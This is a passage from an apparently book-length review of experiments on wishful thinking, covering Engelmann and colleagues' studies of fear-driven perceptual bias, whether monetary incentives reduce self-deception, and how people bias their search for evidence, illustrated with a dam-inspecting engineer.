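Apart from Lench and Ditto's, these experiments mostly concerned things people hoped for or wanted to argue. Engelmann and colleagues studied fear. In their first experiment, sixty people came one at a time to a laboratory in Amsterdam, where each wore a device on one wrist that could deliver electric shocks. Before starting, they tried shocks of different strengths until they had rated the pain between 7 and 9 out of 10 three times in a row.

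A screen then showed the rules for the next 18 trials, for example that right tilts could bring a shock and that the prize for accuracy was €20. In each trial, a small cross appeared for 0.75 seconds, followed by a striped patch for 0.15 seconds. The participant pressed an arrow key to report whether the patch tilted left or right and then stated how sure they were, from 50% to 100%.

The participants then waited between two and eight seconds. If the patch had tilted right, they had a one in three chance of a shock, whichever key they had pressed. If it had tilted left, they were safe. Believing that it had tilted left would therefore make the wait less frightening. At the end of each set of 18 trials, the participants learned how well they had done on average, but they did not learn after each trial whether their answer was correct.

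The second and third experiments took place online and replaced shocks with losses of money. In the second, participants received a sum at the start and could lose a fifth of it at a time, with an animation of an exploding money bag marking each loss. The third used a harder task, which required participants to remember and combine what they had seen. They saw eight patches in four seconds and judged whether the series came from a source that favoured left or right tilts.

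| Experiment | Participants | Judgement | Feared outcome | Low and high prize | Wishful thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Tilt of one patch | Electric shock | €1, €20 | 4 points |
| 2 | 221 | Tilt of one patch | Loss of £0.10 or £5 | £0.10, £8 | 17 points |
| 3 | 426 | Overall tilt of eight patches | Loss of £1 | £0.05, £10 | 4 points |

In all three experiments, participants identified significantly fewer of the threatening patterns than the harmless ones. Engelmann and colleagues could not determine why the bias was so much larger in the second experiment. They suggest that the shock experiment may have attracted people who were not very afraid of shocks, because the recruitment message mentioned the shocks.

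People also differed in how much wishful thinking they showed. In the 2019 version of the paper, about 63% of those in the shock experiment showed some, while the others showed none or leaned towards pessimism. These differences were fairly stable. In the online experiments, a person's bias in one half of the trials correlated at about 0.5 with their bias in the other half.

### Raising the prize 200-fold

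The high prize was 20 times the low one in the first experiment, 80 times in the second and 200 times in the third, but it did not significantly reduce the bias in any of them. In the first experiment, which used shocks, wishful thinking was 1.4 points lower with the high prize. In the second it was 16.6 points with the low prize and 17.0 with the high one, and in the third it hardly changed.

The shock experiment was too small to rule out that the larger prize removed the bias completely. The second experiment gives a much tighter estimate, and makes a reduction of more than about 4.5 of the 17 points unlikely. In the third, a reduction of more than about 1.6 of the 4 points is unlikely. The second and third experiments are therefore consistent with a modest effect, but probably not a large one.

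Participants seem to have noticed the size of the prize. When it was high, they took longer to answer (about 4% longer in the second experiment) and reported concentrating harder. Yet they were no more accurate, as thinking harder about a patch that has already vanished does not make it clearer.

In a 2022 draft of their paper, Engelmann and colleagues distinguish two ways money could reduce wishful thinking. It could make people distort the evidence less or look at it more carefully. Looking more carefully helped little in the first three experiments, so any effect of money would have had to come from less distortion, and they found no effect. In a fourth experiment, where effort could improve the answers, a higher bonus did reduce the bias among some participants.

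### Larger losses and the cost of the bias

The cost-and-comfort model also predicts more wishful thinking when people have more to fear. In the second experiment, some losses were £5 and others 10p. The larger losses made people more anxious, raising their average anxiety rating from 3.39 to 4.15 on a five-point scale. Wishful thinking rose by about 2.7 points, but that could be due to chance.

This result is less damaging to the model than it seems, because bias in the model depends on dread, not directly on money, and participants reported considerable anxiety even about losing 10p. If the larger loss raised their dread by about a fifth, as the ratings might suggest, the model would predict a similar rise in bias, from roughly 15 points to 18, which is close to what happened. A five-point scale is too crude to support this calculation with any confidence, but the ratings do show that a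 loss fifty times larger need not raise dread fifty-fold.

Engelmann and colleagues prefer a different explanation that covers both the losses and the prizes. They propose that people can deceive themselves without effort up to a certain point, which depends on how clear the evidence is, and cannot go beyond it. Someone who has already reached that point cannot deceive themselves further when their fear is greater. A larger prize also gives them little reason to deceive themselves less, since the distortion took no effort. On this account, self-deception is close to an automatic process, and only better evidence can limit it.

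They also estimated what the bias cost participants. When the prize was £8, participants in the second experiment identified 60.3% of the threatening patterns. In separate trials with no possible loss, they identified 71.2%. The difference of 10.9 percentage points, multiplied by £8, comes to £0.87, or about ten minutes' pay on the website where they were recruited.

That figure applies when the truth is threatening, as it would be for an engineer whose dam really is dangerous. When the truth was harmless, wishful thinking pushed people towards the right answer and made them more likely to win. Averaged over both kinds of pattern, accuracy in the second experiment was only 2.7 percentage points lower than in the trials without losses, which at £8 a prize would be worth about 22p. Participants therefore lost much less to their bias overall than the £0.87 suggests, although they could not have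 exploited this, because they did not know in advance which patterns were harmless.

### Fear of losing and hope of gaining

If fear drives the bias, people should show less of it when the same money appears as a possible gain. Engelmann and colleagues tested this in their fifth experiment, with 600 online participants. Half started with £16 and lost 50p each time a loss pattern appeared. The other half started with nothing and gained 50p each time a gain pattern appeared. Over 32 trials, both groups could expect to finish with £8 and could win £1 for a correct answer on one randomly chosen trial.

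People facing losses reported more anxiety and less excitement than those facing gains, and showed about 14 points of wishful thinking. The effect reversed among people facing gains, who were about 5 points better at identifying the patterns that brought them nothing. The amounts of money were the same, so the difference came from how the experimenters presented them.

Hedging may explain part of the reversal. A participant who answers "no gain" has a chance of a consolation prize if no gain comes, much as a farmer can insure against a low price by predicting one. The reversal was small and not statistically significant among people who described themselves as risk-seeking, who would have less use for such insurance. It was also not significant among those who reported the strongest emotions. The group facing gains may therefore have engaged in some wishful thinking, but too little to outweigh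 the hedging.

This may explain why earlier laboratory studies disagreed about whether wishful thinking exists. Most of them offered prizes, which arouse less fear and make it easier to hedge, so they could have missed a modest bias. The explanation is incomplete, because the prospect of gains biased Mayraz's farmers and bakers, and presumably the football fans too. But it suggests that null results about prizes are weak evidence of how people judge dangers. The fifth experiment did not vary the reward for accuracy, so it provides no evidence on whether paying for accuracy would reduce bias more for hopes than for fears.

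### Other explanations for the errors

Participants could have pressed the key for the harmless pattern because they thought doing so would prevent the shock or loss. The instructions stressed that it would not, and participants had to pass a quiz on this before they began. At the end of the second, third and fourth experiments, Engelmann and colleagues asked them again what had determined the losses. The 81% who answered correctly showed 8.3 points of wishful thinking, and the others showed 9.7. The difference could be due to chance, and people who understood the rules were clearly still biased.

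Stress cannot account for most of the gap in accuracy between threatening and harmless patterns. Someone who recognises a threatening pattern may become flustered and press the wrong key, but such errors should be most common when the threat is easiest to recognise, and they were most common when it was hardest. Disrupted judgement also would not make people more accurate on harmless patterns. Yet with the £8 prize, participants identified about 77% of harmless patterns in trials where a loss was possible, compared with 60% of threatening patterns and 71% of patterns in trials without losses. Stress may have added a little to the errors in the second experiment, since average accuracy was slightly lower when losses were possible.

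To check for confusion, Engelmann and colleagues repeated the analysis without people who had found the instructions difficult, made several mistakes in the quiz, forgotten which pattern was threatening, or distrusted the experimenters. They removed one group at a time, and the bias barely changed. It also reappeared when they repeated the shock experiment with 50 new participants.

Any hedging here would make the measured bias smaller than the true bias, as with the farmers and bakers. A cautious participant would favour the threatening answer, so as to win the accuracy prize if they lost money.

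Participants might have knowingly let themselves miss some threats while keeping an accurate sense of how many they missed. Someone who knows they pay little attention to threatening patterns can correct for it, so that their average belief still matches the facts. Half the patterns in the shock experiment were threatening, so participants who made this correction should have given an average probability of 50% that a pattern was threatening. The actual average was 48.6%, a small shortfall but larger than chance would likely produce. Participants had a financial reason to state these probabilities honestly, so the shortfall suggests that at least some of the bias was in their beliefs.

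### Small prizes and quick judgements

The prizes were much smaller than the 200-fold increase suggests. In each experiment, the researchers paid for only one randomly chosen trial at each prize level. The second experiment had up to 48 trials with an £8 prize, so a correct answer was worth about 17p on average, compared with about a fifth of a penny at the low prize. In the shock experiment, the €20 prize was spread over 108 trials, which came to less than 20 cents each. The cost-and-comfort model would still be consistent with these results if distorting a belief has a mental cost well above such sums.

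Simmons and Massey's experiment is better evidence on this point, because the full $50 depended on a single prediction. But $50 is a small stake compared with a career, and none of these experiments shows how an engineer would judge a crack if a mistake could end their right to practise. An experiment that tested this would be hard to arrange.

The judgements were also very quick. In the 2019 version of their paper, Engelmann and colleagues described their finding as "an instantaneous form of self-deception" that left little room for motivated reasoning. They thought that money might matter more when people deliberate, as it did when Zimmermann paid participants to recall bad news about their IQ test. An engineer can spend weeks on a report, return to the dam and ask a colleague to check the measurements. A person who has seen a patch for 0.15 seconds can do none of these things, and the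 football fans and wheat traders could not check outcomes that had not happened yet.

Most of the participants were students, sports fans or people who answer online surveys for small payments. They had no training in the judgements they made and no professional reputation to protect. Engelmann and colleagues compare their tasks to reading mammograms, where researchers regard an improvement of a few percentage points in accuracy as worthwhile. But the bias ranged from 4 to 17 points across the first three experiments, and Engelmann and colleagues caution against using it to predict the size of errors in any particular profession.

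## The view that pay helps only where effort clears up the evidence

On the intermediate view, the evidence, rather than the stakes, limits self-deception. Paying people for accuracy can make them look harder, though it doesn't make them distort what they see any less. If looking harder gives them clearer evidence, they have less room to interpret it in a comforting way. An engineer who glimpsed a crack once from a passing boat cannot see it better by trying, so a bonus would change nothing. An engineer who can return every month to measure a growing crack with a gauge might do so to earn the bonus, and would then find it hard to keep believing the crack was stable.

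For pay to reduce wishful thinking in this way, it has to lead to effort that makes people more accurate, and the gain in accuracy has to reduce the bias. Researchers have mostly studied these two steps separately.

### Pay and ordinary mistakes

The first step rests on an older finding about mistakes that have little to do with hope or fear. In 1999 Camerer and Hogarth reviewed 74 studies of payment in experiments on judgement and decisions. *Reducing cheap talk?* (Bröder, Navarro-Báez and Undorf, 2025) summarises their review as finding that payment helped only where it made people try harder and trying harder improved the result. In a few studies payment made people less accurate, presumably because they switched to more laborious but worse methods. In 2000 Bonner and colleagues reviewed 131 experiments and found that payment was less likely to help with judgement and choice than with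 spotting signals, remembering things or clerical work.

Arkes had argued in 1991 that some errors come from using a quick method to avoid the effort of a better one, and that a reward can make the effort worthwhile. Other errors come from automatic associations, and a reward does little about those because the person never chose them. Lerner and Tetlock came to a similar conclusion in 1999 about accountability, the expectation of having to justify a judgement to others. Accountability can reduce errors from inattention or from overlooking relevant facts, but it does not help people who lack a formal rule that the problem requires, because thinking harder will not supply the rule.

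Many of the older studies offered only small payments, so larger payments might have done more. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Biases* with 1,236 students in Nairobi. Some could earn 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) for a correct answer, and others 100 times as much, which was more than the median student's monthly income. The larger prize made students spend 39% longer on their answers. But it produced no significant improvement in five of the six tasks, and error rates still ranged from 40% to 90%.

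The exception was a pair of trick questions. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 shillings more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings. The answer that comes to mind is 10, but checking it reveals the mistake, because the bat would then cost 110 and the pair 120. With the larger prize, the share of correct answers to such questions rose from 38% to 48%.

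Checking does not help in the same way with another question, about a screening test for breast cancer. Of the women screened, 1% have the disease. The test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. A woman who tests positive has only about an 8% chance of having cancer, but someone who does not know how to combine the three figures could study them for an hour without getting any closer to that answer. About a tenth of the answers to questions in this form were roughly right, and the larger prize did not raise that share.

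Enke and colleagues asked 68 people, mostly experimental economists, to forecast the results. On average, they predicted that the larger prize would improve performance by about a quarter, which was more than it did. The effect may have been smaller because extra thought did little to improve the students' answers. Across the tasks, an extra minute of thought went with a rise of only about one percentage point in the chance of being right.

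Effort may matter more when people already know what to do. In *Can Cognitive Discovery Be Incentivized With Money?*, Osborn Popp, Newell and colleagues gave online participants eight cards that differed in shape, size and colour. Participants had to work out by trial and error which of two groups each card belonged to. Across five experiments with 957 people, larger rewards had no clear effect on how well they learned. In the largest experiment that varied the reward for each person, a ticket for a correct answer was worth $1.23 in some rounds and 2 cents in others.

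A sixth experiment used the same cards but printed the rule on the screen. Its 200 participants saw 24 cards at a time and judged which group had more, with the split always 13 to 11. This time people spent much longer on the more valuable questions and were slightly more accurate. People can recount cards whenever they choose, but they can't produce an insight at will. Similarly, a bonus may well get an engineer to repeat a set of measurements, but it is less likely to make them realise that they have been measuring the wrong part of the dam.

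Paying people to state their confidence accurately can even make it less accurate. In two experiments with 128 and 129 participants, Bröder and colleagues had people study 60 words and predict how likely they were to recall each one. One group could earn up to 5 cents for each accurate prediction. That group made higher predictions overall but remembered no more words than the other group, so its members were markedly overconfident. They were slightly better at telling which words they would remember in the first experiment, but not in the second.

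The payment rule may partly explain the higher predictions. A prediction of 100% earned 5 cents if the person recalled the word and lost 5 cents if they did not, a prediction of 50% earned nothing, and payments for other predictions lay on the same straight line. Someone with a 60% chance of recalling a word would earn 0.2 cents on average by saying 60% and 1 cent by saying 100%. The quadratic rule described earlier does not reward such exaggeration. However, the straight-line rule should also have pushed predictions towards 0% for words that people expected to forget, so it does not fully explain a general rise. Bröder and colleagues also cite experiments by Lebreton and others in which rewards for accurate confidence raised confidence but not accuracy, while the threat of penalties reduced overconfidence somewhat.

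The participants in these studies mostly had no reason to want one answer more than another. The studies therefore help explain when pay makes people more accurate, but they do not show that greater accuracy would reduce wishful thinking. It would do so only if the bias depends on how clear the evidence is.

### Ambiguity and the size of the bias

In each of their first four experiments, Engelmann and colleagues made some patterns harder to identify than others. The first three used the tilted patches described earlier, and the fourth used coloured dots. Wishful thinking was significantly greater for harder patterns in all four experiments.

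| Experiment | What made a pattern harder | Fall in accuracy, easiest to hardest | Rise in wishful thinking, easiest to hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A tilt closer to vertical | 16 points | 5 points |
| 2 | A tilt closer to vertical | 15 points | 9 points |
| 3 | Eight patches with a less clear overall tilt | 21 points | 2 points |
| 4 | A smaller majority of one colour | 21 points | 4 points |

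In the shock experiment, most of the bias came from the hardest patterns, where it was about 8 points. For the others it was about 2.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The same people judged both easy and hard patterns, and the experimenters decided which patterns they saw, so differences between careful and careless people cannot explain the result.

It is less certain that ambiguity gives people more freedom to deceive themselves. Suppose fear biases every judgement slightly, and by the same amount, towards the harmless answer. This usually makes no difference when a pattern is easy, because the evidence strongly favours one answer, but it can change the answer when a pattern is hard, because the evidence is often nearly balanced. The measured bias would then be larger for hard patterns even if people distorted all the evidence equally.

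A rough calculation shows that this could explain the dot results. In the standard model of such judgements, a push that produced 7 points of bias at the accuracy seen on the easiest dot patterns would produce about 11 points on the hardest. The experiment's estimates imply about 7 and 10. The distinction may not matter much to an engineer's client, because clearer evidence reduces comforting mistakes under either explanation.

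Vagueness also affects self-deception that doesn't involve fear. In *Self-deception requires vagueness* (2010), Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer asked people to track dots on a screen as fast as they could. They told some people that speed indicated high intelligence and others that it indicated low intelligence. People adjusted their speed to get a flattering result, but only when the feedback on their performance used vague words rather than exact figures.

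Haisley and Weber found a similar pattern with selfishness in 2010. Participants could divide money roughly evenly with another person, or keep more and leave the other person with a lottery ticket. They chose the selfish option more often when the ticket's chance of winning was unknown than when it was 50%, and they overestimated the unknown ticket's value. The extra selfishness disappeared when participants had committed to a view of such lotteries before they had anything to gain from it. The ambiguity here was in the decision theorist's sense of unknown probabilities, but it gave people the same opportunity to believe what suited them.

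### An experiment in which effort could help

Engelmann and colleagues designed their fourth experiment so that effort would improve the answers. Each of 407 online participants saw arrays of 100 red and blue dots and had to say which colour had more dots. That colour had between 51 and 54. Participants had up to 40 seconds for each array, so they could guess from a glance or start counting. In earlier studies, people did better at tasks like this when they were paid more.

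The threat was much the same as before. Participants began each of two parts with £5 and could lose it £1 at a time on trials where most of the dots were the threatening colour, which was blue in some blocks of eight trials and red in others. The prize for accuracy was 5p in some blocks and £10 in others, and participants were told they would earn more if they focused on the high-prize trials. A separate part had no losses, to measure how well people did without a threat.

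Participants showed about 8.5 points of wishful thinking. They correctly judged 80% of the arrays with a harmless majority and 71% of those with a threatening one. In the part without losses they were right 76% of the time, roughly halfway between, so stress does not explain this gap either.

With the £10 prize, participants took about 17% longer to answer and were right about 1.6 percentage points more often. This was the only one of the four experiments in which a higher prize improved accuracy. But the prize did not significantly reduce wishful thinking. The best estimate is a fall of 1.4 points, and the data are consistent with anything from a rise of about 1 point to a fall of about 4.

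Accuracy was 21 points higher on the easiest arrays than on the hardest, and wishful thinking was about 4 points lower. At that rate, the 1.6-point gain in accuracy would be expected to reduce the bias by only about 0.3 points, too little for an experiment of this size to detect. The overall result is therefore weak evidence either for or against the view.

### The participants who counted

Engelmann and colleagues then looked for the people whose effort had changed most. In a questionnaire after the experiment, 53% of participants said they had never counted the dots, 38% said they sometimes had, and 9% said they always had. Their response times support these answers. The table combines these times with estimates from the 2022 draft of the paper.

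| Counted the dots | Participants | Average time per answer | Accuracy with low and high prize | Wishful thinking with low and high prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 214 | 3.1 seconds | 73%, 74% | 8.0, 8.2 points |
| Sometimes | 154 | 6.0 seconds | 75%, 77% | 11.8, 7.8 points |
| Always | 36 | 14.4 seconds | 86%, 91% | 2.6, 3.2 points |

The higher prize had the clearest effect on people who sometimes counted. They took 32% longer to answer with the higher prize, compared with 7% for those who never counted and 14% for those who always did. Their wishful thinking also fell by about 4 points, or a third, while it stayed the same among people who never counted. Those who always counted showed so little wishful thinking at either prize that it could have been due to chance, so the prize had little bias to remove.

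Engelmann and colleagues conclude that the prize reduced wishful thinking by getting some people to count. Counting gave them better evidence about the majority colour, which made it harder for them to believe what they wanted. That would also explain why prizes made no difference in the other three experiments.

The result fits the view but is fragile. The fall among people who sometimes counted barely reaches statistical significance, and the data are consistent with a true fall of anywhere from almost nothing to almost 8 points. When the analysis includes everyone who counted at all, the fall is about 3 points and is no longer significant. There is also no good evidence that the prize affected the groups differently. Its effect was 4.2 points larger among people who sometimes counted than among those who never did, but the standard error of that difference is about 2.8 points, so it could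 easily be due to chance.

The fall in bias also looks too large to come from better accuracy alone. With the higher prize, people who sometimes counted became only about 2.6 points more accurate. At the rate seen across the easy and hard arrays, that improvement would have reduced their bias by about half a point, but it fell by 4 points. Counting might protect against wishful thinking in some way that a clearer picture does not, perhaps because someone who has counted 53 red dots would have to contradict a definite number to believe what they wish. But it is at least as likely that chance exaggerated the effect.

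Another difficulty is that participants chose for themselves whether to count. Someone who cares a lot about money might count the dots when £10 is at stake and, separately, indulge less in comforting beliefs because being wrong could now lose them the money, as the cost-and-comfort model predicts. The people who always counted may also have been careful people who would have shown little bias anyway. Engelmann and colleagues also cite in support the finding that participants who reported concentrating harder showed less wishful thinking, with about 3 points less bias for each step up a five-point scale. The same doubt applies to this finding, because no one assigned people to concentrate.

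The researchers had not committed in advance to dividing participants this way. Four days before the experiment, they registered a plan whose main prediction was that the higher prize would reduce wishful thinking among participants as a whole, which did not clearly happen. The plan mentioned relating differences in bias to answers in the final questionnaire, but not counting. A few hundred people can be divided in many ways, and some of those divisions will show an effect by chance. Difficulty was part of the plan, and its effect appeared in four experiments, while the result for people who sometimes counted comes from only one.

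A better test would randomly assign participants to look at the same dots for either 40 seconds or one second, and offer both groups the same high and low prizes. If the view is right, the high prize should reduce wishful thinking only among people with time to count. Comparing the fourth experiment with the first three is a poor substitute because they differed in many ways besides the time allowed.

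### Free distortion up to a cap

The cost-and-comfort model did not predict that prizes would fail where effort was useless, so Engelmann and colleagues revised it. The revised version formalizes their idea that self-deception is effortless up to a limit and impossible beyond it.

The cap, *k*(*s*), shrinks as signal precision, *s*, rises. In this model, *s* is the probability that a person's evidence gives to the true answer, so it runs from 0.5 for worthless evidence to 1 for conclusive evidence. As before, *M* is the prize for accuracy and σ*qZ* is the strength of the dread.

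Without a mental cost, the earlier formula for the distortion reduces to σ*qZ*/*M*. With a cap, the distortion *d* is whichever limit comes first:

*d* = the smaller of σ*qZ*/*M* and *k*(*s*)

Wishful thinking, *W*, is twice this, as in the original model. When dread is strong compared with the prize, the cap applies and *W* = 2*k*(*s*). Neither a somewhat larger prize nor a worse harm then directly affects the bias.

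The prize can still have an indirect effect, because people choose how much effort to put into getting clear evidence. The model sets the cost of effort at *cs*², so each small increase in precision costs 2*cs* per unit. The same increase adds *M*(1 − *s*) per unit to expected winnings. People stop where the two are equal, which gives

*s* = *M* / (*M* + 2*c*)

This formula applies to people who do not foresee that clear evidence will make comforting beliefs harder to hold. Anyone who expects this has a reason to examine the evidence less carefully.

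For example, let *k*(*s*) = 0.4(1 − *s*), σ*qZ* = 6 and *c* = 2.5. With a prize of 10, precision is 10/15, or 0.67. The cap is then 0.4 × 0.33 = 0.13, and *W* is 0.27. The table shows the effect of raising the prize, both where effort can improve the evidence and where precision is fixed at 0.67.

| Task | Prize *M* | Precision *s* | Cap *k*(*s*) | Limit set by money, σ*qZ*/*M* | *W* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
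| Either | 10 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Effort helps | 40 | 0.89 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Effort is useless | 40 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Effort is useless | 90 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

In this example, quadrupling the prize removes two thirds of the bias where effort helps and none where it doesn't. The dots that people could count correspond to the second row and the patches they only glimpsed to the third, though the real effect among people who counted was much weaker than in the example.

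The last row shows that even in the revised model, a large enough prize can restrain self-deception directly. In this example the prize must exceed 45, because only then is the limit set by money reached before the cap. The model does not predict how high real stakes would have to be.

Engelmann and colleagues wrote the revised model to fit results they already had, so its agreement with them is not independent support. The model also does not easily explain another of their findings, that people who reported more anxiety about losing money showed slightly more wishful thinking, by about 1.6 points for each step on a five-point scale, although the evidence for this is weak. If everyone had reached the same cap, more anxious people would not have been more biased. Perhaps the calmer participants had not reached it, but then the higher prize should have reduced their bias directly. Alternatively,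 anxious people may have higher caps, which the model does not explain.

If the view is right, a town council could reduce wishful thinking about its dam without paying a bonus, by installing a gauge on the crack and requiring monthly readings. The readings would make the evidence clearer however hard the engineer worked. The experiments support this approach better than they support bonuses, since clearer patterns reduced the bias in all four, while a higher prize appeared to reduce it only among some participants in one. A bonus would be most useful where the engineer knows which measurements are needed and the council does not.

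## When more effort does not make judgement more honest

An expert engineer inspecting a dam decides which measurements to take and when to stop. The people who counted dots had no such choice. Every dot was on the screen, and counting could only bring them closer to the right answer. The engineer, however, can also put extra work into finding a reason to dismiss an alarming reading. Kunda argues that wishful thinkers need a plausible justification, and hard work may supply one. A bonus for accuracy could then leave the engineer more confident in a mistaken belief that the dam is safe.

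### Stopping when the news is good

Suppose the dam is dangerous, but each reading has a 30% chance of looking reassuring. An engineer who relies on one reading will be wrong 30% of the time. A second engineer repeats the measurement after each alarming reading, in case the instrument was at fault, and accepts the first reassuring one. With up to three readings, this engineer recognises the danger only if all three are alarming, which has a 34% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). A third engineer decides beforehand to take three readings and follow the majority. The table shows how often each approach wrongly passes the dam.

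| Maximum number of readings | Stop at the first reassuring reading | Take them all and follow the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 22% |
| 5 | 83% | 16% |

More work makes the second engineer's judgement worse but improves the third's. The second engineer's mistake is to discard the earlier readings, since two alarming readings and one reassuring one still point to danger. But someone who hopes the dam is safe can easily find fault with the first two, and a council that sees only the final reading cannot tell that there were others.

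Patients are less likely to seek a second opinion after a good diagnosis than after a bad one. That may not be wishful thinking, because serious diseases are often rare, and a rare diagnosis is more likely to be mistaken. *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation* (Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot, 2019) ruled out this kind of explanation by using a game in which the two possible conclusions differed only in how welcome they were.

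The 84 online participants watched televisions and telephones pass along a factory's conveyor belt. They had to say whether it was a television factory, where 60% of the items were televisions, or a telephone factory, where 60% were telephones. They could watch for as long as they liked before answering. The researchers had randomly given each participant an "investment" in one type of factory. Participants gained points whenever they visited that type and lost points whenever they visited the other, whatever they answered. They also gained points for correct answers and lost points for wrong ones.

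People watched fewer items before concluding that they were in the welcome factory, and a smaller majority was enough to convince them. They correctly identified about 75% of the welcome factories and 69% of the unwelcome ones, or 6 percentage points of wishful thinking on the measure Engelmann and colleagues used. A second study with 92 people produced the same pattern. The stakes were very small, at one cent per 100 points, and participants never knew how many points an answer was worth. The experiment therefore shows that people stop early even when they are paid for accuracy, but not whether they would watch longer if they were paid more.

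Watching for longer may not help either. Gesiarz and colleagues fitted a model in which a person moves step by step towards one of two conclusions as evidence comes in. In the version that fitted best, participants started slightly closer to the welcome conclusion and also moved towards it more readily. The starting point matters less as evidence builds up. Giving more weight to welcome evidence is harder to correct, and Gesiarz and colleagues warn that it could make the bias grow as people see more.

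An example shows when that would happen. Someone has invested in telephones but is in a television factory, and sees six televisions and four telephones in every ten items. Under Bayes' rule, each item should multiply the odds that the person is in the matching factory by 60/40, or 1.5. The table gives the probability that the person assigns to the truth.

| Bias | After 10 items | After 30 items | After 60 items |
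|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 92% | 99% |
| Head start worth one telephone | 60% | 88% | 99% |
| Each telephone counts as 1.25 televisions | 60% | 77% | 92% |
| Each telephone counts as 1.6 televisions | 46% | 38% | 27% |

In the third row, the person's belief falls further behind the unbiased one between 10 items and 30, but still moves towards the truth. More evidence leads people away from the truth only if they give welcome items enough extra weight to outweigh the majority, which here means counting each telephone as more than one and a half televisions. The participants in the factory game probably gave welcome items much less extra weight than this, since their slower answers were more accurate than their faster ones. In *The cognitive mechanisms behind wishful predictions*, Strueder and Park found the same two tendencies using a similar analysis. People needed less evidence to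 predict an outcome they wanted, and more readily took the evidence as favouring it.

Stopping a search for evidence early can be sensible. *Individual Mental Abilities vs. the World's Problems* points out that searching further is a waste of time for someone who knows that it cannot change their mind. This is a problem for paying for accuracy, because an engineer who already believes that a dam is safe will see little chance that another reading would change that belief, and so little chance that it would earn the bonus.

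### Choosing what to look at

People can also bias a search by choosing where to look. Strueder, Looi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Predictions Under Uncertainty*, asked participants to predict the colour of a square drawn at random from a grid when they had reason to hope for one colour. Some could see the whole grid, while others uncovered squares themselves and decided when to stop.

In the first of three studies, the searchers favoured evidence associated with the outcome they wanted, and their early findings affected how much more evidence they looked at. Yet their predictions were no more wishful than those of people who saw all the evidence. This appears to be because wishful thinking was weaker among people who searched more, which offset the effect of this selective search.

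The searchers decided for themselves how long to continue, so this result may not show that searching longer makes people more honest. The two follow-up studies point to two possible explanations. One is effort justification, in which people who have worked to uncover evidence feel they ought to use it. The other is selective stopping, in which people who find welcome evidence early tend to stop and predict what they hope for. The long searches would then mostly be those that began with unwelcome evidence, and these may end in less hopeful predictions whether or not the extra searching made people more honest. A bonus that made people search longer would help under the first explanation but might do nothing under the second.

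The bias among people who saw the whole grid is also hard to interpret because they may have guessed the colour they wanted without misjudging its chances, as with the picture cards described earlier.

An earlier experiment by Scherer, Windschitl and colleagues (2012), in *Hoping for more*, also found that attaching money to one answer affected both what people sampled and what they predicted. But Chaxel, Russo and Kerimi (2013), in *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation*, found no sign of a biased search in three studies of shoppers who leaned towards one product but had not yet chosen. In the third study they found a bias towards supporting information after people had chosen, so their method could detect one. This suggests that an engineer who has already told the council that the dam is safe may search less fairly than one who has not yet committed.

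In *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs*, Kaanders, Sepulveda and colleagues (2022) briefly showed 28 people two patches of dots and asked which had more. The participants then had four seconds to look at either patch before answering again. They spent longer looking at the patch they had chosen, especially if they were confident, and those who did this most were least likely to change their minds.

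In a second experiment, with 18 people, the researchers controlled the viewing times in one of two sessions. In that session, extra time viewing the chosen patch no longer made people more likely to stick with it. Kaanders and colleagues conclude that the bias depends on people choosing their own evidence. But people who were free to choose may have looked more at the patch they had already decided to stay with, in which case the decision caused the looking. In both experiments second answers were more accurate than first ones, so even a one-sided search was better than none. These participants were defending an earlier answer and had no reason to hope that it was true, so a search driven by fear could turn out worse.

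### Choosing a vague source

An assessor may also choose whom to ask. Castagnetti and Schmacker (2022), in *Protecting the ego*, gave 445 people at Warwick University an IQ test and asked how likely they were to be in the top half of their session. They asked a comparison group whether a random number each person had received was in the top half of a small set. Everyone received three hints about the answer and had a better chance of winning £6 if they stated their beliefs accurately.

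About half the participants could choose how to receive the hints. One option gave explicit good and bad news. The other was less informative and replaced bad news with a grey sign reading "...". Anyone who wanted the money should have chosen the first. Among participants judging a random number, 17% chose the vaguer option, perhaps because they did not understand the difference. The share was 36% among those judging their own intelligence.

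Participants also chose between two equally informative options, one with bad news in grey and the other with good news in grey. About 74% of those judging their intelligence preferred the bad news in grey, compared with 47% of those judging a number. People were therefore willing to make the hints easier to misread, even though they could have used them to earn more.

The researchers assigned the remaining participants a type of hint. People judging their intelligence reacted less to bad news than to good news when the bad news came in grey, but not when it was explicit. People judging a number showed no such imbalance in either case. Those who received explicit bad news were, on average, no longer overconfident at the end. The vagueness of the hints therefore seems to have mattered more than whether people chose them, though choosing let people have vague hints when clear ones were available.

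In the experiments reported in *Hedonism as a motive for information search*, people valued accuracy most in a source, but many also liked sources that leaned towards good news. Most of these people were willing to give up some accuracy for a source like that, and people who sought out such sources were more confident in the beliefs they formed.

Consulting a source biased towards one's existing view isn't always a mistake, however. *Deciding to be wrong* points out that such a source will recommend a change only when it is sure that one is needed. An engineer who believes a dam is safe might reasonably consult a colleague who rarely raises an alarm, because an alarm from that colleague would be strong evidence of danger. Reassurance from the same colleague would be very weak evidence of safety, and the engineer goes wrong only by giving it more weight than it deserves.

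### Whether skill supplies better excuses

If reasoning mainly produced excuses, the people who reason best should be the most biased. Kahan, Peters and colleagues reported something like this in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), based on an experiment with 1,111 American adults. Some participants saw these results from a fictional trial of a skin cream.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
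|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

About 75% of the patients who used the cream got better, compared with 84% of those who did not. The cream can seem to work because the largest number, 223, is the count of users who got better, but far more patients used the cream than did not. People with better numerical skills were more likely to notice that the recovery rate was lower among users.

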